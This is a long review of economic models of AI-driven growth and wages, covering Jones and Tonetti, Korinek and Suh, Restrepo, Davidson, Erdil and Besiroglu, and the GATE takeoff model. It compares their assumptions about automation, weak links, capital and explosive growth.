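Jones published the broader argument in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He thinks it is distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise growth above its long-run rate, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Risks could arrive sooner than these gains, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. His example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

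Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, stresses the delay. A post on his blog, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), quotes a calculation from the essay in which replacing all cognitive labor adds just 19% to GDP. In the same issue, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* (2026). By Jones's reasoning, even a fall that large does little for total output until it lets machines do new tasks.

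The word "modest" describes only Jones's view of the next decade or two. In slides from February, Jones predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and argued that changes can be large even if they take 30 years instead of 5. Jones also allowed for a gloomier possibility, that electricity, computers and other great inventions merely kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer. Jones's example of slow deployment is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organized by the US military's research agency.

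### Criticisms from Coey and McCluskey

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's paper as a measurement of past automation but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds. A growth economist ten years ago would have been familiar with the model's building blocks, and Coey thinks recent AI progress calls for new ones.

One of Coey's suggestions is to let researchers target weak links, the tasks that hold back output. They can't do so in the model, because a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. In practice, weak links offer the largest rewards. Jones and Tonetti can answer that the same incentive existed throughout the period they measured, so the automation rate of 1.7% already includes its effects. That answer works for the past but is less convincing for a future in which a few remaining tasks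 limit the whole economy and AI makes it much cheaper to work on them.

Coey also wants a separate feedback loop for AI, in which better AI speeds up AI research. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so a discovery about AI has the same effect as one about car engines. Machines do improve more quickly in their fast case, but they assume the higher speed rather than derive it from AI research. AI may also change the research equation, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Even a moderate change in φ, which governs how quickly ideas get harder to find, from −2 to −1 would raise the one-third in the formula for Φ to one-half. Φ in the slow case would then be about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode.

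Coey's proposal to add digital workers is less of a challenge to the model. It would give them their own term in the production of each task, alongside people and machines, and let firms accumulate them through investment. But the model already lets firms accumulate machines, and machines can completely replace people at any task they do well enough. Digital workers change the forecast only if they can do tasks that the model expects machines to do badly, or if firms can accumulate them much faster than ordinary capital.

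Coey's last point is about tasks that people and AI do together. In the model, better machines never make a person better at a task that remains human. Jones and Tonetti partly deal with this by splitting a task in two, so that, for example, AI drafts a contract and a lawyer checks it. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, mostly accepts the equations and thinks they would produce his forecast if given his assumptions. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he expects robots to be able to do general labor about as well as a typical person by around 2030. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

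Bayesian Investor is right that data from that period can't rule out a break in the trend. His strongest evidence for a break concerns work done on computers, and includes measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete. He mostly asserts that the pattern extends to physical work, though he cites two robotics projects as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. Jones can reply that self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations long before they were widely used. But Jones also said the technologists had been right about AI's development in recent years, according to the newsletter Future Economist, whose author attended a lecture he gave in Berkeley.

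The two forecasts are also closer than they first appear. In the later version of the fast case, growth is already 13% in 2040 and keeps accelerating.

McCluskey argues that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. This holds in the model, where full automation leaves machines as the only input. But McCluskey also expects limits such as energy to restrain growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. An essential input that grows slowly would limit output even if robots did all the work, and σ would again determine by how much. Jones and Tonetti's model includes neither energy nor land, so it can't show whether growth would reach McCluskey's 30% before such limits slowed it.

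## Korinek and Suh: growth and wages with and without a limit on task difficulty

Korinek and Suh's central question is one that Jones and Tonetti leave open, whether machines will ever do the last human tasks. They take the speed of automation as given and work out what happens to output and wages if human work has a maximum difficulty and if it doesn't.

### The race between automation and capital

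Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation each one takes. At any time, machines can do every task up to a certain difficulty, and this frontier rises steadily as computing advances. A unit of capital and a unit of labor are interchangeable in tasks below the frontier, while only people can do the tasks above it.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 400 machines and 100 equally important tasks. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets eight machines and each of the others gets two workers. Labor is scarce, so a worker earns much more than a machine. If the frontier rises until machines can do 80 tasks, every task has either five machines or five workers, and one more worker adds no more output than one more machine. If the frontier rises further, some workers have to do tasks that machines also do, and wages stay at what a machine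 earns.

Wages can therefore collapse while a fifth of all tasks still require people. When this happens depends on the number of machines per worker. With 900 machines, the frontier would have to reach 90 tasks before wages collapsed. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, while investment makes the remaining human work more valuable, and wages depend on which happens faster. The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect where labor stops being scarce, so a weak-link task raises wages only while there are too few people to do it.

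Wages start to fall somewhat before that point. Automating a task raises output, because plentiful machines replace scarce workers, but it also moves those workers into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. The gain in output outweighs this downward pressure only in the early stages. In one example, with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, wages rise nearly sevenfold as machines take over the first 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Korinek uses this example in a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, to warn that workers could gain from automation for a long time before the effect suddenly reverses.

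### Four scenarios

The simulations differ only in the path of automation. Each begins with machines doing 61% of tasks and labor earning 66% of income, and each uses a σ of 0.5.

| Scenario | Limit on task difficulty | Assumed automation | Output growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | None | Human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year | About 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
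| Baseline AGI | Yes | Machines can do everything after 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Yes | Machines can do everything after 5 years | The same 18%, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | None for some tasks | A rapid burst, then slow progress | About 2% a year in the long run | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

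In the business-as-usual scenario, the human share of tasks falls from 39% to 32% over the first 20 years. In the baseline AGI scenario, it falls by about 2 percentage points a year until it reaches zero. Wages then settle about 64% below their starting level and stay there however much output grows. People as a whole still get richer, because the model has one type of household, which owns all the capital. In an actual economy, the fall in wages would hurt anyone who lives mainly on them.

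Wages can collapse without full automation, as the "bout of automation" scenario shows. In this scenario, AI takes over a large part of human work within a few years, but some tasks stay out of reach, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages fall because the economy has not yet built enough machines to make labor scarce again, and they recover once investment catches up.

In the 2024 JVI slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek gave each of three outcomes a probability above 10%: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within three to five years.

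### What depends on the assumed speed

Once machines can do everything, production needs only capital, and long-run growth is

(yearly output per unit of capital − impatience − depreciation) / 2.

The 2 reflects how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Korinek and Suh set the other values at 0.5, 0.04 and 0.1, which gives 18%. The speed of automation is not in the formula, so it determines when the economy approaches 18% growth but not the rate itself. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. The 18% therefore depends mostly on an assumption about how productive machines are without people. In the lecture, Korinek suggests judging such figures by asking how long robots and server farms would take to double their own number. At 18% growth, they would take about four years.

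The 2% in business as usual, in contrast, comes directly from the assumed speed. When automation is slow, long-run growth equals the rate at which human tasks disappear divided by 1 − σ, or 1% divided by 0.5. With the same parameters, other speeds give very different results:

| Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (business as usual) | 2% | 2% |
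| 4.5% | 9% | 9% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 13.5% | 18% | 9% |
| 18% or more | 18% | None |

So an economy without a limit on task difficulty can also grow by 18% a year, with wages growing just as fast. But wages don't always rise in such an economy. If tasks are automated too quickly, investment cannot keep up, and wages stagnate even though some tasks always remain for humans.

The rate in the first column is how fast computing advances multiplied by how quickly human tasks become rarer as difficulty increases. Korinek and Suh can therefore state the condition for permanently rising wages either as automation being slow enough or as there being enough very difficult work.

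Korinek and Suh also ask what a government would do if it wanted wages to grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it down, so that the human share of tasks fell by 9% a year. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. Slowing automation would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

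### Automated research and scarce resources

In all four scenarios technology stands still, apart from automation. One extension lets machines do research too. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date once

automated share of research > human share of production × (1 − θ).

Both shares refer to what machines can do, and θ has the same role as Jones and Tonetti's φ. If θ is −2, the value Jones and Tonetti assume for φ, the explosion begins when machines can do more than 75% of the tasks in both research and production. Wages also become infinite, because better technology raises what even an easily replaced worker can produce. But the proof sets σ to 1, which removes the weak links, so the 75% threshold does not apply to an economy in which every task is essential.

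A second extension adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages now peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. As machines are added, there is less of the resource for each one, so investment becomes less profitable and eventually only replaces what wears out. Automation continues and outpaces capital accumulation, whether or not task difficulty has a limit. With technology fixed, output also stops growing.

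Korinek and Suh find both forces plausible but leave modeling them together for later work. Their results therefore don't show whether automated research would find ways around scarce resources quickly enough to keep growth and wages rising.

### Does human work have a maximum difficulty?

The argument for a limit is that the brain is a finite computer, so no human task can require more computation than a brain can perform. Korinek and Suh don't regard new kinds of jobs as a counterexample, because they think these jobs recombine old mental steps. A prompt engineer, for instance, decides what result to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the answer and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed.

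This argument seems right about individual mental steps, but it doesn't show when machines will reach the limit or whether using them will be affordable. It also assumes that a machine able to do each step can do the whole job.

The argument on the other side is the long history of new work. By Briggs's figure, about 60% of American workers have jobs that did not exist in 1940. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the share among professionals at 74%, and reports that job titles added since 2000 made up 9.9% of all labor in 2018. An older study that it cites found that new work made up 8.5% of employment in 1980, 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000, though each figure has a different baseline. None of these numbers shows that the new work was harder for machines, which an unlimited range of difficulty would require.

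Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, initially favors the unlimited case, partly because many people now do narrow versions of work once done by scribes or philosophers. AI might also help people take on harder tasks. But Nottingham eventually accepts the economist Phil Trammell's point that firms have a strong reason to automate the remaining human tasks if those tasks pay well. Korinek and Suh leave out this incentive, since their automation frontier rises at the same speed whatever workers earn.

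*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it. With a fixed stock of capital, the human share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly. Yet if it is hard enough to substitute one task for another, wages rise for a while and then stagnate. Firms leave the remaining tasks to people only because machines are still inefficient at them, so higher wages would lead to more automation. When capital can accumulate, growth explodes, but wages still stagnate in the long run. For wages to rise forever, people must always have tasks that machines can't do at any reasonable cost, not just tasks that machines still do inefficiently.

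New tasks can still matter a lot in the short run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030. It assumes that people gain one new task for every two that are automated in its modest scenario, one for every four in its substantial scenario, and none in its extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Wages in office, sales and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher.

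The average wage rises even in that case, because they assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in the return on capital. Their approximate formula implies that the average wage would fall if capital grew by less than about 1% instead. If one new task appeared for every two automated, the average wage would rise almost regardless of how capital responded, so new tasks protect wages most when investment is slow.

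People may also want humans to keep doing some jobs even when machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labor would stay scarce and wages could grow even after machines could do everything. But such preferences might not last. It would be hard to defend leaving cases to human judges if AI judges proved much fairer.

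### Restrepo: work that growth does not need

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo drops the assumption that every task is essential. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Producing energy, growing food and doing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary if growth can continue while its quantity stays fixed. Restrepo suggests hospitality, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

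He assumes that computers can eventually do every task at a finite cost and that computing power grows without limit. Machines then take over all bottleneck work, because any bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep doing some supplementary work forever.

Wages for that work do not keep rising, because no one can earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Suppose a computer could do a hotel receptionist's job for $40 an hour. If receptionists earned $45, hotels would switch to computers. A human receptionist can keep the job indefinitely, but only at a wage below $40. As the economy grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

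Restrepo estimates that the brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. By his figures, computing power grew by 29% a year between 1980 and 2007. If that growth continued and replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, computers would need roughly 40 to 60 years to match 3.5 billion workers.

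Output eventually grows as fast as computing power, so the same 29% would mean nearly explosive growth. Letting AI do research raises growth further but doesn't make it accelerate forever, because Restrepo assumes the growth of computing instead of deriving it from investment. In an economy made up mostly of computers, the growth of computing would depend on how quickly computers and power plants could produce more of themselves. Korinek and Suh's 18% is based on the same quantity.

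Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient economy their labor must be worth at least that much where they are. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the economy Restrepo starts from has only labor and no machines. Korinek and Suh's workers start out with plenty of capital, and after full automation they earn exactly what they would have earned with no machines at all. Workers in a separate zone would need machines too, and would have to pay what the automated economy pays for them. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the yearly return on capital before depreciation rises from about 16% to 50%. Restrepo's result therefore gives today's workers much less protection than it first appears to.

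Wages also depend on what limits progress toward AGI. If the main constraint is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If it is algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a task, so people whose skills machines still lack may earn a large premium for years and then lose it when the breakthrough comes.

Restrepo treats the demand for human contact as another obstacle that enough computing can overcome. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for live performances, which people attend partly to see other people perform. Restrepo himself thinks live performances may stay human.

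### Physical work

Marc Bara of the ESADE business school doubts that computers can do every task with a finite amount of computation. His paper *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates physical from cognitive tasks and assumes that the physical ones need far more computation. If machines can never do at least one essential physical task, or if computing power stops growing, labor keeps a positive share of income.

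A high but finite computing requirement only delays the outcome. In Bara's example, a physical task takes ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Labor's share of income falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero. The dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, machines would take over physical work after about 27 years instead of 92.

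Korinek estimates in the lecture that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive, so AI confined to that work would not by itself cause a dramatic takeoff. But it would make automating physical work extremely valuable, and he expects heavy investment in doing so. Bara's growth rate for computing is fixed, so it does not respond to that incentive.

The 50% share also depends on the assumption that σ between cognitive and physical work is 1. If σ were below 1 and machines could never do some physical task, labor's share would climb toward 100%, as it does when Jones and Tonetti reserve 3% of tasks for people.

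## The argument that machines able to replace workers would bring explosive growth

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by 18% a year after full automation because machines can then build more machines without more workers. Many standard growth models predict fast growth for the same reason. The argument doesn't depend on when such machines will arrive, so an economist could accept it and still expect ordinary growth for the rest of the century.

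### Labor that investment can buy

An economy can spend part of its output on machines, buildings and research, but it can't buy a larger population. In most growth models, labor is therefore the one major input that investment can't increase. A standard production function shows why this matters:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is the number of workers. If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%. Wear and tear doubles too, so eventually all investment goes into replacing old machines. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of sending more and more laptops around the world, which helps until there are no more people to use them.

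If machines can do everything workers do, a firm can copy a factory and its workforce together. Twice the capital then produces twice the output:

Y = q × K,

where q is the yearly output of each unit of capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, then

growth = s × q − δ.

Population does not appear in this formula, and growth continues at the same rate even if technology never improves.

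Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they have since revised, that full automation will come eventually even if machines never get cheaper, as long as someone can build them at some price. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs ten times a worker's wage. If wages grow 2% a year, the worker will cost more than the machine after about 116 years.

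### What 30% growth would require

Suppose, for illustration, that an economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so q, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.4. If machines replaced all workers and q stayed the same, growth would no longer depend on population, but it would be 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3%, which is no faster than the world's recent rate of about 3%.

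To grow 30% a year at the same investment rate, the economy would need a q of 1.75, meaning each dollar of capital produces $1.75 a year instead of 40 cents. A q of 0.875 would be enough if the economy invested 40% of its output, but with q still at 0.4 it would have to invest 87.5%. Better technology could also raise q, but getting from 0.4 to 1.75 would take about 150 years if q rose 1% a year, and about 30 years if it rose 5% a year.

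Cheap machine workers could raise q much sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. The average American worker produces over $100,000 of output a year, so at first a substitute at that price would pay for itself within months. Their equation gives the following results at different prices, using the investment and depreciation rates from the example:

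| Cost of one machine worker | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 1.75 | 30% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 25% |
| $100,000 | 0.4 | 3% |
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 1% |

Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth at $15,000 because they ignore depreciation. They calculate that if machine workers and other capital wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output to grow that fast, as some East Asian countries have invested. The $15,000 price is also very uncertain. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power raises it to $150,000, and they concede that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current hardware prices. But those prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate $150,000 would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

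The $15,000 does not include the cost of a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, and if every machine worker needed one, full automation would not speed up growth. That conclusion is too pessimistic, since much work needs no body, robots can work longer hours than people, and mass production would lower their price. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that hardware does not hold robots back, because industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But the growth rate depends on the cost of robots, which this argument does not address.

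Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate as a benchmark but acknowledges having no credible estimate of q for an economy of robots, data centers, power systems and mines. With Korinek and Suh's values, an economy would have to invest 56% of its output to grow at 18%. If it invested 25% of its output and lost 5% of its capital a year, q would have to be 0.92 to reach the same growth rate.

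*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US data on what each industry buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with current production methods. This is the maximum rate, and it requires the economy to concentrate on the industries most important for reproducing its own capital. The 20% example, by contrast, leaves most output for other uses.

### Adding ideas

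The argument so far has assumed that technology stays constant or improves by itself. In research-based growth models such as Jones and Tonetti's, output also funds research. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same returns to research, with 1% more research effort eventually producing about 0.32% more ideas. After full automation, 1% more output pays for 1% more machines and 1% more research. The extra machines raise output by 1%, and the new ideas raise it by about another 0.32%. Because each increase in output leads to a larger one, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case.

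The general condition is

d + 0.32 > 1,

where d is the percentage by which output rises when everything investment can buy rises by 1%. Growth can therefore accelerate with d as low as 0.68. With a fixed workforce, d is only about a third, so the loop would fade even if machines did all the research.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that growth in models of this kind eventually fades if returns to capital are even slightly less than constant. This is correct if technology does not improve. Research allows returns to fall somewhat below constant without growth fading, though the critique also predicts that the 0.32 would fall toward zero as AI researchers multiplied. Growth would then stop accelerating, but it could still be fast for a long time if d were close to 1.

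### How likely the authors think it is

In the 2021 report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that before about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, and machine workers would restore it. Korinek gives a similar history in slides from 2026, in which labor was reproducible in the age of farming, became the bottleneck in the industrial age and will be reproducible again with AI.

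Davidson estimates a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive this century, and a more than one-in-three chance of explosive growth if it does. Together these give the report's headline figure of more than 10%. In an appendix, Davidson gives a personal estimate of about 30% for explosive growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu describe that 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson states no such condition. Without such AI, Davidson mostly expects growth to slow, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

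Erdil and Besiroglu, who later worked on the GATE model, conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives, which on their scale means 33% to 66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Elsewhere they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen, and Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts those odds at slightly better than even. The two estimates are consistent only if they also think the chance of widespread automation is at least about 75%.

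Trammell and Korinek conclude, without giving probabilities, that growth will almost certainly rise sharply if machines become good enough substitutes for workers in production. They find that the size of the increase depends on how easily machines replace people and on natural resources.

### Regulation, resources and alignment

Governments could restrict the training of large models, keep AI out of courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at 10% to 33%. Because AI would bring great wealth and military power, they expect AI rules to work like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped weapons from spreading. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, so a lasting ban would need increasing surveillance.

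Their historical example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, with little success. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country will let AI run its own hospitals. Davidson replies that one permissive country would be enough, though a small one would have to grow extremely fast for years before world output grew by 30%.

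Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy and build on nearly 100 times as much land. A hundredfold increase in output would allow about 17 years of 30% annual growth, even if the economy never used resources more efficiently. Based only on how often new bottlenecks have appeared in the past, they estimate a 40% chance that one would block explosive growth. They lower this to between 10% and 33% after considering particular resources.

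Trammell and Korinek include land in their model. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and the workforce is fixed. If capital earns a third of income, output grows by 1.5% a year in the long run. If machines replace workers and land keeps 5% of income, capital earns the other 95% and output grows by 20% a year. This also partly answers the knife-edge objection, because growth is still 13 times as fast even though returns to capital are slightly below constant.

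The calculation assumes other inputs can replace land easily enough to keep its share of income at 5%. If land or minerals were essential, their share would rise toward 100%, and output could eventually grow only as fast as the economy learned to use them more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen soon, because natural resources earn under 5% of income and that share isn't noticeably rising.

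Power plants may take a long time to build even if sunlight is plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu model this as a delay between saving and finished investment. They treat the effect as minor, but an average delay of a little over three years would reduce growth from 30% to about 19%, well short of explosive. They respond to the concern about slow construction by noting that China has sustained growth of around 10% and briefly reached 15%, and that AI would help with construction.

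Limits set by physics are much further off. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle do the work of 10^17 human brains. They put the chance that such limits will block explosive growth this century at 1% to 10%.

Difficulty with alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, could prevent explosive growth even without regulation. Companies might not deploy systems they can't trust, or might keep people in charge of important decisions, so people would still do those tasks. If people kept doing a quarter of tasks and σ were one-third, automating the rest would raise output at most eightfold. Growth would average 30% a year only if the full increase came within eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the values for σ and the share of human tasks are both pessimistic, and again put the chance of a block at 10% to 33%.

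Official statistics might miss the boom. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that measured GDP growth can even slow while productive capacity grows faster, because the measure weights each good by its share of spending.

Erdil and Besiroglu give five of nine objections a 10% to 33% chance each of blocking explosive growth, and the other four a 1% to 10% chance. If the five each had a 20% chance and were independent, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that none of them blocked it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even, partly because they expect the objections to be correlated. For instance, if AI is good at solving problems, it should help overcome several bottlenecks at once. That is plausible, but they don't measure the correlation, so their final probability is largely a judgment.

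### Why automating research alone may not be enough

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production has a more certain effect on growth than automating research. Once machines can make more machines, the supply of workers no longer limits output. If technology also improves at a constant rate, growth accelerates, because each generation of machines can build the next one faster. Firms would also have a strong reason to direct research toward better machines, since labor would no longer be the scarce input.

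If machines do only the research, production still needs people. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by about 1% and funds 1% more automated research, but that research improves technology by only about a third of 1%. The next round yields a ninth of 1%. The rounds add up to one and a half times the original improvement, so with the population growing by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year in the long run instead of 0.33%.

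Research could still surge for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. But many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and research may also need data that only a larger economy can generate. The explosion in production that Farboodi and colleagues find also needs both data and capital to accumulate.

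The one-third figure is an average for the whole economy, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence of much higher returns in computer chips and software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models those differences and finds that growth can explode with little automation outside software research. Automated research could also speed up the invention of machines that replace workers in production, so Trammell and Korinek doubt that research would stay the only automated part of the economy for long.

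## Models that start from computing power

The case for explosive growth after full automation leaves open when machines will be able to replace workers, and how fast the economy grows before then. Some takeoff modelers try to answer both questions by starting from computing power. In their models, spending buys chips, which combine with better algorithms to make up effective compute. The effective compute used to train an AI system determines what share of tasks it can do. Automating those tasks raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and part of the gain is spent on more chips and better algorithms.

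### Davidson's framework

This approach comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), which is mainly about AI's abilities and secondarily about growth. Davidson asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to all of them. A task counts as automatable only if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

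Davidson calculates the answer by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the additional effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do them all. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Davidson's best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, the first would take 10^32 FLOP and the second 10^36, which is 10,000 times as much.

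The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ among people suggest one or two. If the hardest tasks can be learned only from long stretches of work, rather than from examples lasting a few seconds, the gap could be more than five. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible.

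The speed depends on three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

These factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Davidson estimates that human effort and investment alone would raise the total by about half an order of magnitude a year, so AI would cross the gap in about eight years. A more detailed simulation that includes additional bottlenecks gives 12 years. If AI helps with the research and the rest of the economy, the simulated time falls to five years.

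Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does as much of each as people did. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. If AI workers become almost free, output can rise up to another fourfold before the human tasks limit it. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Davidson applies the same reasoning to research, so automating half of it at least doubles yearly progress at first. The full model also includes equipment, which limits the gains. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold.

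Better research then increases effective compute. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research led to about five doublings of operations per dollar. For software, each doubling of spending led to only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median time from AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to do 100% was about three years, and 80% of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for reaching 100% was 2043. The training requirement mattered most, followed by the size of the gap. Centering the requirement on 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 moved the median date to late 2033. A wider gap lengthens the time from 20% to 100%, but if the final requirement stays the same, full automation happens sooner because partly capable AI arrives earlier and helps with the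 research.

The simulations also give growth rates for the world economy:

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of world output | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | About 170% |

Davidson warns that these rates are too high, because in the model firms put AI to work as soon as it is capable, with no delays caused by governments, customers or managers. Leaving out delays matters most in the last two rows, where even a two-year delay would be longer than the boom.

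Another weakness is that investment follows a schedule Davidson wrote in advance. The world "wakes up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. After that, labor and equipment for hardware research grow by about 17% a year, and labor for software research grows by 25%. Davidson calls these assumptions hacky. The model doesn't explain why investors would wait until that moment, and it doesn't test whether the spending would pay off.

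### How GATE works

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and describes it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Its own model, GATE, keeps the link between computing power and the automation of tasks but derives investment from the expected payoff. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how to split computing between training AI and running it. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. By default, the planner knows exactly how much computing it will take to automate each task.

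The technical paper, *GATE*, builds the economy from a few equations. With the default values, the main ones are:

effective compute = physical computing × software efficiency

growth of software efficiency = constant × (research spending)^0.14 / (software efficiency)^0.32

output = constant × (work done by people and AI)^0.65 × (ordinary capital)^0.35.

The second equation has the same form as the research equation in Jones and Tonetti's model, but it covers only algorithms. A similar equation covers chips, and both kinds of progress slow as they approach technical limits. In the third equation, "work" combines all tasks, with a σ of about 0.6.

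In this model, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once training reaches 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, close to Davidson's figure. The share starts to rise about six orders of magnitude below that point, and each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds about 15 percentage points. AI can also make up for less training by reasoning longer on each task. This can have the same effect as up to about 300 times more training compute, but it makes the task much more expensive to run.

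Users of the model can set the requirement for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, as Davidson estimates it would without help from AI, going from the lowest setting to the highest would take 16 years. By comparison, GATE's default planner automates the economy in roughly a decade.

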